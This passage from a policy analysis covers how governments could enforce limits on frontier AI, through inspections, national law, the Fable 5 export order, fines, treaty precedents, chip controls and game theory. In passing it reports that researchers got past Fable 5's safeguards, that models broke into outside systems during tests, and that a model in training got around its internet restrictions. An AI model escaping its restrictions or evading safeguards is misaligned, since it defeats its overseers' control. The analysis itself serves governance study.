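These checks on people all weaken as AI takes over more of the work. If a project needed 20 people instead of 287, the chance of at least one report in the earlier example would fall from 94% to 18%. The organizers could also choose those 20 more carefully. Interviews and employment records would reveal less too, because the project would recruit fewer people from other companies.

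Baker and colleagues point out that some people would remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. A technician may know that a building contains 10,000 unregistered chips without knowing what they compute. Personnel checks could therefore still help find hidden hardware even once they were no longer much use for detecting work on forbidden ideas.

To enforce a research ban, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using AI models for AI research. Scher thinks this would be much harder than monitoring human researchers. Labs already scan users' requests for signs of work on biological weapons, but a request to speed up training code can look like ordinary programming. Inspectors would have to read a lot of legitimate work, much of it containing trade secrets or personal information, to find the forbidden research.

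The 16-chip allowance also offers much less protection against this kind of research. Sixteen H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model at a tenth of their top speed would produce about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Those copies couldn't train a frontier model on the same hardware, and they would need some of the chips for experiments. But they could search for better methods around the clock at a site inspectors weren't required to visit. How dangerous that is depends on whether a model that can run on so few chips can do original research.

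Controlling the models would be easier than reading everyone's requests. If only a few labs had systems that could automate AI research, embedded evaluators could check who used them and for what. This would stop working once somebody stole such a model or published its weights. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab could undo that training, but the people who did so would be additional potential witnesses.

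### How much warning there would be

Breakout time is how long a violator takes to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break a limit. Other governments can respond only in the time left after they detect the violation. If breakout takes 12 months and detection takes nine, they have three months to respond.

A private lab in a country that enforces the limit would have the least chance of getting away with a large run. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 over 38 days. If an inspector noticed a run of that length in its first week, officials would have about a month to stop it and could do so by cutting the power. Today's methods are probably good enough for this if the inspectors are already in the building and the run is large.

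A government that openly abandoned an agreement could move much faster. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass MIRI's ceiling in three hours and complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. With a million, the larger run would take six days. Other countries would know at once if it expelled the inspectors, but they might have only days to decide what to do. The government might not have to repeat such a run, because it could start from frontier models that labs already have. The breakout time would then be the time it takes to get from those models to superintelligence, which nobody knows.

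Secret projects would be slower, but much of their breakout time could pass before anyone noticed. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 1.6 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and intelligence agencies would probably find it before then. A cluster of 1,000 would need 16 years. MIRI's draft agreement would give a country 24 hours to open a suspicious site after the Executive Council ordered an inspection. But the council needs unanimous consent, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory.

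Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, which would give others ample warning. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think governments can track chips well enough. Their draft would instead allow limits on yearly chip production, so that no country could build up a large stock before leaving the agreement.

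Better methods would shorten all these times. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds a year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that started three years from now could match that 16-year run in about seven months. Inspectors who could safely miss a cluster of that size today would then have to find it within months.

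## Whether national law can hold the labs

An inspector who finds a dangerous training run can stop it only if a law forbids the run and gives somebody the power to intervene. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has such a law. Their frontier AI laws require labs to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents, and the EU can also take a model off its market. The US government's most forceful intervention so far relied on a 2018 export law.

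### What the laws in force require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

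These duties apply only if a company supplies the model in Europe. A lab that trained a model in Texas and used it only to build its next model would mostly fall outside the Act.

California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside a lab. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but the office could not order a lab to stop if a summary was alarming. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law, and Illinois has its own frontier AI law. Business Standard notes that the European, Californian and New York rules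 set no limit on how quickly models may improve themselves.

Federal policy is weaker still. President Trump's order of 2 June rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* calls the accord a commitment to "self-police". An auditor might discover that a lab was ignoring its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to make it stop.

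| Rule | Trigger | Stage of work covered | What officials can force | Maximum sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Supply in the EU, with notice of large training runs | Disclosure, testing, withdrawal from the EU market | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million revenue for the main duties | Release and internal use | Disclosure | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
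| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmarks | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing | None | June 2026 |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls and audits | Nothing | None | September 2026 |
| Export Control Reform Act | For a single company, a letter from the Commerce Department | Transfers abroad or to foreigners | A stop to transfers without a licence | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 2018 |

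An earlier federal rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, did cover training. It used the Defense Production Act to require labs to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it required only information. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a president could revoke a limit set by executive order just as quickly.

### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

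On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any "foreign person" anywhere. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed sharply about the danger. According to Spencer Fane, researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's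 GPT-5.5 could find them too. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited, in the U.S. Code, lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department can impose an interim control by informing a single company that it needs a licence. But this power covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process.

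The other provision is a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. The published rule lets BIS send a letter to a single company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal. Lutnick's order went much further, since it covered all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation. Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq).

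It is also unclear whether letting foreign customers use a model remotely counts as exporting it, since they never receive the weights. According to Mondaq, BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the Commerce Department lacked this power.

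The government could reply that foreign labs can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument doubtful. The rules don't treat a company giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though people can likewise work backwards from the program to its source code.

A control on the weights would be much easier to defend. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says the government's authority is plausible and applies most cleanly to the weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so this control would mainly affect a lab's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

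No court settled these questions before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Three days later Lutnick let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to detect security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and cooperate on future releases. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence requirement again but did not say what would justify doing so.

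The US government can therefore cut off everyone's access to a frontier model within hours, even on contested legal grounds. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed, and the episode ended in less time than most lawsuits take. The episode probably made it harder for OpenAI to refuse the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products.

The order is a poor model for a lasting limit, though. It left Anthropic free to train another model, and even a stricter export rule would not have stopped the company's American staff from doing so. Anthropic also argued that consistently applying the standard used for Fable 5 would halt almost every new frontier release. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that separate enforcement decisions can gradually become a rule that nobody debated. A lab planning a months-long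 training run needs to know the rule in advance.

### What a fine costs a lab

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, and 3% of 365 days is about 11 days. If a lab has a 50% chance of getting caught and then pays the maximum, the expected fine is

0.5 × 0.03 × 365 ≈ 5.5 days of turnover

Anthropic recently postponed a training run by six weeks. A lab that broke the law to avoid a delay of that length would save money if the delay would have cost it more than about 13% of its turnover during those six weeks.

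For a growing company, the fine is even smaller relative to current turnover, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a lab's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current turnover, and the expected fine is less than two. American state fines are almost negligible. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

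This sum understates the deterrent in some cases. A company that keeps 10% of its turnover as profit would lose almost a third of a year's profit to the maximum EU fine. Google could face a much larger fine than a company that sells only AI if the Commission counted the turnover of Google's whole group. Labs also care about their reputation with customers, and a regulator could fine them again for further violations. But a fine capped at 11 days' turnover is still a weak deterrent for a lab that expects a violation to put it months ahead.

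Losing access to a market costs a lab far more than a fine. If a lab earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a one-year exclusion costs it 73 days of revenue. At the same 50% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is about 36 days of revenue, more than six times the expected fine. The U.S. Code (2019) has a similar penalty for export violations, allowing the government to bar a violator from exporting, on top of a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A lab barred from exporting could lose much of its foreign business.

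If a government took away a lab's chips, the lab could not train a competitive successor to its current model, however much money it had. Shareholders could lose most of their investment, which may be many times the company's current revenue.

The threat of prison can deter executives when a fine would not, because a company cannot serve their sentence for them. The U.S. Code allows up to 20 years in prison for anyone who willfully breaks export law. A chief executive might accept a 50% chance of the company paying a fine but refuse a much smaller chance of going to prison. Because the violation must be willful, prison is a better penalty for breaking a compute limit than for misjudging what a model can do. Prosecutors could more easily prove that a lab knowingly exceeded a compute limit than that it knew a new model would cross a capability threshold.

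Very heavy penalties can also be hard to use. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and all of them lost it because of a dispute between the company and the government. Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement, since a long shutdown could damage confidence in the American AI industry. If a lab expects officials to back down, it has less reason to fear punishment, whatever the statute allows.

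The power to interrupt a training run avoids much of this problem. If officials stop an illegal run in its second week, the lab has wasted the computing time and has no finished model, so the government doesn't need an enormous fine to cancel out the lab's gain. No frontier law in the table gives officials this power, although a bill introduced in July would create a government kill switch, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

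### Who would do the checking

The 50% chance in these calculations is too high unless regulators employ people who understand frontier training. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on other things, such as promoting European AI. California sends its incident reports to an office that mainly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York is giving its new duties to its financial regulator, which has experience with powerful companies but much less with training runs.

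In the June episode, the federal government was able to test repaired safeguards but depended on another company to find the fault in them. Officials acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Government evaluators at CAISI later tested the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", Spencer Fane reports. Anthropic has since agreed to provide computing power for joint research with the government. This will help the agency, which has few chips of its own, but also make it more dependent on a company it may have to restrain.

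Labs could pay for their own supervision, as American nuclear operators do through fees that cover most of their regulator's budget. If five labs each paid 0.1% of $50 billion in yearly revenue, an AI regulator would have $250 million a year, enough for 500 specialists at $500,000 each. Rules on share ownership and a waiting period before joining a lab would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the pool of applicants.

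### Whether labs would move abroad

Opponents of limits often predict that labs would leave a country that adopted them. A frontier lab is harder to move than an ordinary software company because it needs buildings full of chips and as much electricity as a city. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, and a connection to the grid can take longer. In 2024, though, xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in an empty factory in Memphis in about four months, by its own account, with the help of gas turbines. A government that wanted to attract a lab could offer it a suitable site and quick permits.

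The lab would also have to get its chips and models out of the country. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to many destinations. Sending a model's weights to a foreign branch would be a much clearer export than letting a customer ask the model questions. So the export law that Lutnick stretched in June to cover ordinary users is well suited to stopping a lab from taking its models abroad.

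Foreign researchers might gladly follow a lab abroad, but its American employees might still be bound by US law. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and several companies pulled their American staff off such work. The government could write a similar rule for AI research that was illegal at home. But the rule would do little to stop a foreign researcher from joining a new company abroad and using a method they remembered.

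Investors also make it harder for the labs to move abroad. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A listed company would have to tell its shareholders about a plan to move, which would give the government time to react. American courts would also keep jurisdiction over its American directors and assets during the move.

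A lab can move its offices abroad more easily than it can replace its customers. The EU applies its AI Act to any company that supplies models in Europe, wherever it trains them. If the United States likewise banned the sale of models made in violation of its limits, a lab that moved abroad to avoid those limits would lose its home market.

So far companies have mostly responded to unwelcome rules by withholding products. In 2024 Meta kept a model that handled images as well as text out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The following year *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was reviewing the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to move, and it stayed. These cases involved much milder rules than a ban on training, so they don't rule out a lab moving to escape one.

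A lab's incentive to move abroad would depend on how long the limit delayed its work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If a safety test delayed every lab by three months, a lab that spent a year moving would fall behind its competitors. If the government stopped them all for ten years, the same move could put it far ahead. A long national halt would therefore need strict controls on chips, weights and staff from the first day, and even those might not stop foreign founders from building a new lab elsewhere.

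### What labs did under their own promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Anthropic needed no regulator's permission for the change. The company can now keep training when competition is closest, which is also when a voluntary pause would set it back most.

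Labs did stop some work later in the year. After the breach of Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at new products and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

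OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The company stopped most training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as most use of them with software tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training once confident in additional safeguards. Business Standard reports that OpenAI described the pause as harmful to its competitive position. This is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up useful work without knowing how soon it could restart. But outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what it had stopped.

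In its latest delay, Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, Amodei said on 30 November. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News. He says the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, although most other accounts describe only the delay to training.

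InfoCom, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8% on the news. The rise suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one day's trading can't show why they were buying. They might react very differently to a year-long pause, especially if competitors carried on.

METR's evaluators could have noticed if Anthropic broke its summer promises, but they had left the company before Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Securities law now gives Anthropic another reason to tell the truth about the delay, because investors could sue if the company lied about something important to its share price. But investors would first have to discover the lie, and securities law would not prevent Anthropic from openly ending the delay.

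California's law comes closest to turning a lab's promise into a legal duty. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, so a promise to pause would be enforceable if the framework included it. But Anthropic keeps a separate framework for California alongside its own policy, and the fine covers only breaches of the California framework. The law also lets a lab weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

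## How an international agreement would bind a private company

A Californian law has no force in Shenzhen. An international agreement could cover both places, but treaties bind states, not companies, so each government has to impose the limits through its own law. Each state promises to forbid certain activities on its territory, and its legislature turns that promise into a statute. An agency then bans or licenses the activity, inspectors check what companies are doing, and national courts punish violations. If a government skips one of these steps, its companies can carry on much as before.

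### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private plants

Governments have taken all of these steps under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. They had to involve private industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and textile dyes, for example, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas.

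Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and must make violations a crime. A plant that handles more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it to its government, which forwards the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A plant that handles more than ten tonnes must also admit OPCW inspectors at 48 hours' notice. The inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with the declaration and can take samples.

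The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that made these duties enforceable against companies. Under that act, anyone who knowingly makes or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. BIS, which also runs the export controls that shut down Fable 5, collects the declarations and escorts the inspectors. If an owner refuses entry, officials can get a warrant and impose a fine.

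| Step | Chemical weapons in the US | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty obligation | In force since 1997 | None |
| National statute | Implementing act of 1998 | No federal limit on training |
| Licence or prohibition | Ban on weapons, declarations for listed chemicals | Voluntary sharing of models before release |
| Inspection | OPCW inspectors with American escorts | Evaluators whom a lab invites |
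| Penalty | Prison for making weapons, fines for refusing inspectors | State fines for breaking disclosure rules |

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't enter an American commercial plant until 2000, three years after the convention came into force. If AI methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after a delay of that length, a company within a fixed compute limit could do work that once needed 27 times as much compute. Governments could avoid some of the delay by passing the necessary national laws in advance, to take effect on the same day as the treaty.

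The OPCW's pace of inspection would also be too slow for AI. In a normal year, the OPCW visits about 240 of the roughly 5,000 commercial sites open to inspection, so an average site would wait around 20 years for a visit, though more dangerous sites are visited more often. That is tolerable for chemical plants because an owner can't easily rebuild one in the 48 hours before inspectors arrive, but an AI lab could stop a training run and move the files within an hour.

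Chemical companies also had less to lose than AI labs would. Hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons. Members of the convention restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the American industry association supported joining partly because it feared losing as much as $600 million a year in exports. A ceiling on AI would restrict the main product of the companies it covered, so governments should expect much more resistance.

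Congress weakened the inspections in the 1998 act, which lets the president refuse any that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A similar national security exception in an AI law could leave the treaty with little effect, because a president could keep foreign inspectors out of any lab he or she considered vital.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development. This would give international officials more power than the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has, since the OPCW can report a violation but cannot close a factory. A direct power to pause would save time when a training run lasts only weeks. However, Congress would first have to give such an order force in American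 law before it could legally bind an American lab.

The US has no obvious agency to carry out the order either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has given any one institution clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a US agency with statutory emergency powers, whose reviews allied countries could eventually recognize. A treaty would be hard to apply without such an agency, which would also be useful on its own.

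### Bond v. United States

The 1998 act reached the Supreme Court in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had fathered a friend's child, Bond spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

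In 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault that state law already punished. They left in place a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, which allows Congress to carry out a treaty by passing laws on matters it could not otherwise regulate.

A frontier lab could not rely on Bond's defence. It trains models on thousands of chips and sells those models around the world, and Congress can regulate that as interstate and foreign commerce without a treaty. The case is more relevant to a broad research ban. If a prosecutor used such a ban against a doctoral student with a few chips at home, the prosecution might fail for the same reason as the one against Bond, unless Congress had stated clearly that the law covered such people.

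A treaty wouldn't remove the free-speech problem either. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. If a ban on publishing AI research violated the First Amendment, a treaty with China requiring the ban would not make it constitutional.

### Treaties without inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better against companies than against governments. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, after the attacks had killed many people.

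The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires its members to forbid biological weapons on their territory, but no inspectors check whether they do. The Soviet Union signed and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989.

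Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain about a violation to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching violators. AI labs and their governments could make the same objections.

Biopreparat illustrates a risk in relying on governments to apply a treaty to companies. If a government wants a lab to break the limit, its laws and police won't stop the lab and may help hide the violation. Then only inspectors who answer to somebody else, or informants such as Pasechnik, are likely to expose it.

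Governments have also written a treaty that left out activities they could not check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Americans and Soviets disagreed about a complete nuclear test ban only over the number of inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

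The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new warheads. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

An AI agreement on this model would ban training runs large enough to detect from outside and leave small experiments legal. Governments could adopt it sooner than MIRI's draft because it needs fewer foreign inspectors and no interviews with researchers. But labs would probably put more effort into small experiments, just as weapons designers moved their tests underground, and the better methods that resulted would weaken the ban.

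### Chips, cloud access and export controls

Governments can also put pressure on a company through its suppliers, and can do this to a foreign company without a treaty. In April 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had violated US sanctions and then misled officials about it. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within a month. To have the order lifted, it paid $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team for ten years. The US government chose the team, which reports to BIS as well as to the company.

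US controls can cover goods that no American company made. In 2020 the government began requiring licences for certain chips that foreign factories produced for Huawei with American tools or software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021. But in 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The restrictions had also given China a strong reason to build a supply chain outside American control.

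The same method could enforce a limit on AI. Chipmakers would sell only to labs that accept inspection, and cloud companies would rent out computing power on the same terms. A lab that rents its chips could lose access immediately, but one that owns them could keep using them until they wore out. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Lawfare, calls for the United States and its allies to regulate their own frontier labs, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate to keep countries outside the group from undercutting them.

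Another plan would change the chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explain how manufacturers could, for perhaps ten years, stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These run existing models efficiently but lack operations needed for training. Regulators would mainly have to supervise a few manufacturers, so companies could keep selling AI services without an inspector reviewing every job.

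Stopping production doesn't remove the chips that labs already own, so governments would have to monitor or retire those. They would also need China to make the same change in its own factories.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the supply of chips is most useful as a bargaining tool. In Salib's view, Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development if there is no deal. The threat would be credible because the US already restricts chip exports. But it works only if Beijing believes that the US will ease the restrictions once it complies. A country that expects them to return will keep building its own chips either way.

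### What middle powers could do

Countries without a frontier lab still have customers that the labs want. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would admit a company's models to their combined market only if the company accepted testing before deployment and independent audits. They produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output, so a lab that refused would lose a lot of business.

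Regulators can also use market access to gain entry to a company's premises abroad. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories in India and China, and it can block imports from a factory that refuses inspection. A coalition of middle powers could similarly require a lab to accept embedded evaluators at its headquarters as a condition of selling in their markets. The lab's own government might forbid this, particularly if the lab also did military work.

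Countries agree on civil aviation standards through the UN's aviation agency, and national authorities apply them. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends that agency as a better model for AI than nuclear control, because AI is already part of everyday life. In 2021 the United States judged that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of the standards, so Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the US for more than two years. The airlines therefore wanted their own government to meet the standards. A coalition would want labs to put the same kind of pressure on Washington.

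However, a lab would accept a condition only if complying cost less than losing the business at stake. It might submit to three months of tests to keep a quarter of its customers. It would be much less likely to give up pursuing superintelligence, which it may expect to earn far more than its current products.

| Route | Without China | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that halts frontier development | Chinese labs could catch up and continue | Leading labs would be outside it |
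| Conditions on chips and cloud access | Strong at first, weaker as China makes better chips | Difficult, since American firms design most AI chips |
| Export controls on foreign firms | Yes, as with ZTE and Huawei | Much weaker |
| Middle-power market access | Yes, for products sold in those markets | Yes, for products sold in those markets |

Of these routes, only joint market conditions could therefore work without both powers, and they are better suited to testing products than to stopping research. Some middle powers, including the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, have a stronger tool in principle, because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain and could refuse to supply labs that exceeded a limit. But they depend on the United States for their security, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the California-made light source used in ASML's most advanced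 machines.

The United States could also do more alone than the usual estimates of its lead imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs. For example, they learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American labs have already shown to work. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow. That makes a unilateral slowdown of some months more plausible, but a halt lasting decades would still need China's participation.

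### Why rivals race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows the team down. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. If their enmity, e, is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good as their own. If e is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is

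s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

Suppose the leader could take 30% of full precautions and still match a rival that took none, so Δ is 0.3. With complete enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make everyone safer, because losing the race would matter less.

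Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. The second finding is a reason for caution about proposals that labs publish common measures of capability, such as perplexity. Without a binding limit, a lab that learned its rival was just behind might cut its safety work.

The model covers a single race with a known finish, so nobody can reward or punish a rival over time. *IAEA Solution* (2022) uses a model that runs indefinitely and finds that a leader can sometimes share part of its technology in return for a rival's restraint. Under some conditions, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear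 technology.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose two governments have agreed to a limit and one of them considers cheating. It gets B if both keep the agreement, G if it cheats unseen and L if it gets caught. If the chance of detection is p, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

B ≥ (1 − p) × G + p × L

which can be rearranged as

p ≥ (G − B)/(G − L)

With illustrative values of 6 for B, 10 for G and 0 for L, the chance of detection has to be at least 4/10, or 40%. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation, but they do need to catch at least that share early enough for other countries to respond. Weaker punishment raises the required chance, to 80% if a government that got caught still ended up with 5.

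The value of cheating also depends on how dangerous the government thinks superintelligence is. Suppose unseen cheating is worth 10 if the resulting system stays under control and −10 if it escapes. These numbers are again only illustrative. If x is the chance of escape, then

G = 10 − 20x

At a 10% risk, G is 8 and the required chance of detection falls to 25%. Above a 20% risk, G is less than B, so a government would do better by keeping the agreement even if it were certain to get away with cheating, and no detection is needed.

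*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* is more cautious. It argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, but treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. A government that sees almost no risk, and expects to gain more from winning than it would lose by coming second, might prefer a race even to a perfectly enforced pause. President Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests that he sees little risk.

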